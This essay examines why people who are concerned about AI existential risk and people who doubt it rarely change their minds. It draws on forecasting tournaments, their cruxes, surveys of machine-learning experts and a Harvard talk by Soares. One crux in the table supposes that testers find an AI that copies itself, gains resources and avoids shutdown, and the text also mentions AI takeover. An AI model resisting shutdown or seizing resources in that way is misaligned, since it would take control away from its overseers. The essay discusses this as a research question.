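The two groups ended almost as far apart as they began. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics' *average* fell slightly, so it's hard to say that they moved at all.

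Argument doesn't explain most of the concerned group's five-point fall either. Six of them lowered their estimates. Three said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover. The study defined catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that people survived might not count. The sixth gave no reason.

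Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. In a final survey, both groups listed the best arguments for each side, and their lists largely matched. Sceptics wrote that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for doom is mostly theory. The concerned participants gave the same points when describing the sceptics' view. This is close to passing an ideological Turing test, although the researchers compared the lists themselves instead of asking outsiders to tell them apart. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

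It was also a hard test of persuasion, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already been through the first tournament. Academics who work with their rivals on other subjects seem to change their views more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried such collaboration, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. But rival academics can often run an experiment together, which isn't possible for the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

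### A disagreement about timing and evidence

The two groups were closer on some other questions than in their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe harm included causing extinction, halving the population or making human life miserable.

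The concerned participants and the sceptics differed most about timing. When asked in what year AI would have as much power over humans as humans have over other species, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic answered 2450. Some sceptics also objected to being called sceptics. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The disagreement over dates reflected a deeper one about what counts as a good reason. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group was more willing to follow a theory, and pointed to the many large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. So a critic who gives sceptics another careful theoretical argument may be offering the kind of evidence they discount.

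### A worked crux

Rosenberg and colleagues also wanted to know what would change these people's minds. They asked participants to find cruxes, mostly questions whose answers would be known by 2030, and to estimate the risk of catastrophe given each possible answer.

The report gives an example with invented numbers. A concerned person puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out to today's estimate:

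20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged 15% instead, this person would already expect the news to be reassuring and should lower their estimate now. A crux therefore isn't guaranteed to move someone in a particular direction. Here the estimate would probably rise by about 5 points, with a smaller chance of falling by about 19.

Rosenberg and colleagues measure how useful such a question is by comparing it with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The question in the example provides about 5% as much information as the oracle, but for about half of the concerned participants, no question in the study was more informative.

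The next table shows how some of the real questions would change each group's median estimate. The researchers calculated the "if not" figures from participants' other answers.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
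| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 28% | 17% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 24% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first question is one of the best for bringing the groups together. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but that is still far below the concerned group's 25%. Sceptics also think a positive finding is very unlikely. The researchers therefore expect the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

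Both groups would also respond strongly if people they trust changed their minds. This could be conformity, but the researchers think participants would more likely take the change as a sign of surprising new evidence.

On the question about mathematics, the concerned group forecast a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%, but AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. By their own forecasts, this should hardly affect what either group thinks about catastrophe. A list of AI's achievements in mathematics therefore doesn't address these sceptics' reasons for doubt.

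### Experts who barely know the argument

The participants in that project knew the arguments well, but many people who build AI don't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract says that 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 37% knew at least a little about it.

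People who knew less about safety research also tended to worry less. One concept in the survey was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than from rejecting the arguments, but worry could also lead people to read about safety. And AI safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, could make up a large part of the group that knew the concept.

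Field tested this more directly by randomly assigning each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the readings had no statistically significant effect.

The survey is weak evidence that experts are hard to persuade, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups that size would miss an effect of d = 0.6 about half the time, though asking people the same questions before and after the reading makes the test more sensitive. The rebuttals in Schmid and Betsch's experiments on vaccines and climate change had benefits of only 0.2 to 0.3. If a five-minute reading had an effect that small on AI experts, the survey would probably not have detected it.

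### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports audience members' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who gave estimates both before and after the event, the median rose from 50% to 70%.

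That makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Those who did change depended heavily on how much they already knew:

| Heard about the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
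|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so the fall in the last row could easily be due to chance. The trend across the whole table is much clearer.

### What one audience can show

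The same people answered both surveys, so the results show that their answers changed over the evening, but not why. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. About half of the roughly 180 people present didn't complete both surveys, and some of them may have left without answering because they were unimpressed. To separate the effect of the arguments from everything else, the researchers would have needed a similar audience that heard a talk on a different topic. They also didn't ask again weeks later to see whether the change lasted, and AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' debates had mostly faded within months.

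The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Those undergraduates might have responded quite differently to Soares.

The comparison *within* the audience is more useful, because everyone heard the same talk and people started with similar estimates regardless of how familiar they were with the topic. High starting estimates alone therefore don't explain why the experts' views didn't move. But people rated their own familiarity after the event, so someone surprised by the talk may have decided that they hadn't known much before.

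Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments give better evidence about ordinary people. The participants hadn't chosen to attend an event, and they were randomly assigned to read about existential risk or not, so the headlines probably made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe.

### Do experts resist the argument, or have they already weighed it?

One explanation for the Harvard result is that experts resist arguments that threaten a view they are known for. Another is that they took these arguments into account long ago. Suppose a good argument should double the odds of catastrophe that a person assigns when they first hear it. A newcomer who starts at 50% should move to about 67%, but someone who took the argument into account five years ago should stay where they are. Someone who refuses to listen would also stay put, so we can't distinguish the two by surveying people before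 and after a talk.

Some evidence favours the second explanation. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could describe the other side's arguments and named events that would change their minds. Experts also sometimes change their views when they learn something new, as happened with *AI 2027* when critics found errors in its model.

But Karger and colleagues think the results of their tournament fit better with the idea that people search for evidence that confirms their views. Participants who were most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, where nobody could soon prove them wrong, but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people would be.

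People who have considered the arguments may still have judged them badly. After eight weeks of discussing the same arguments, the concerned group's median risk estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Reasonable people can keep disagreeing because they start from different assumptions, such as how quickly the world usually changes, but with a gap this large, at least one group's assumptions or reasoning must be badly wrong.

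Neither explanation fits the AI researchers in Field's survey who had never heard of instrumental convergence, since people can't weigh or resist an argument they haven't heard. The word "expert" obscures this difference in familiarity, because at Harvard it meant someone who said they knew the arguments about existential risk, while in Field's survey it meant someone who knew machine learning.

The institute's forecasts offer a way to tell the two explanations apart. If testers find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's risk estimate should rise from about 0.1% to 1%. Sceptics who invent a reason to stay at 0.1% after that finding were resisting. The same is true of concerned participants who said they would worry less if respected colleagues did, but don't when that happens.

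### Whom a rebuttal should address

Repeating an argument more clearly won't move committed experts who have already weighed it. A critic needs to show them something they don't know, such as an error in their calculations or a new test result. Asking what would change their minds is a good start, because it avoids weeks of work on a point they don't care about.

If people are resisting, even new evidence may not persuade them when it comes from the other camp. The critic may do better to convince someone those people trust. A superforecaster who came to take AI risk more seriously might influence other superforecasters more than any safety researcher could.

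On either explanation, a rebuttal that restates familiar arguments should be written for people who haven't made up their minds, including many AI researchers. It should explain terms such as instrumental convergence, even to machine learning experts. It should also include the premise the original speaker left out and identify the forecast or causal claim the dispute depends on. Koçak and colleagues likewise think mapping a disagreement may help onlookers even if the people arguing never agree.

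Undecided readers are easier to persuade, and therefore easier to mislead. None of the 15 newcomers at Harvard lowered their estimate after listening to Soares, who had written a book on one side of the question. Nobody has tried the same experiment with an equally good speaker on the other side, who might have moved them just as far the other way. Their change of mind is therefore not evidence that Soares is right. Critics who write for newcomers should also include the best reply to their own rebuttal, because these readers are the least likely to know it.

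Changing what people believe about a risk is also different from getting them to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. That finding is useful for a campaign, but a reply about lost jobs doesn't answer someone who has argued that AI can't cause human extinction.
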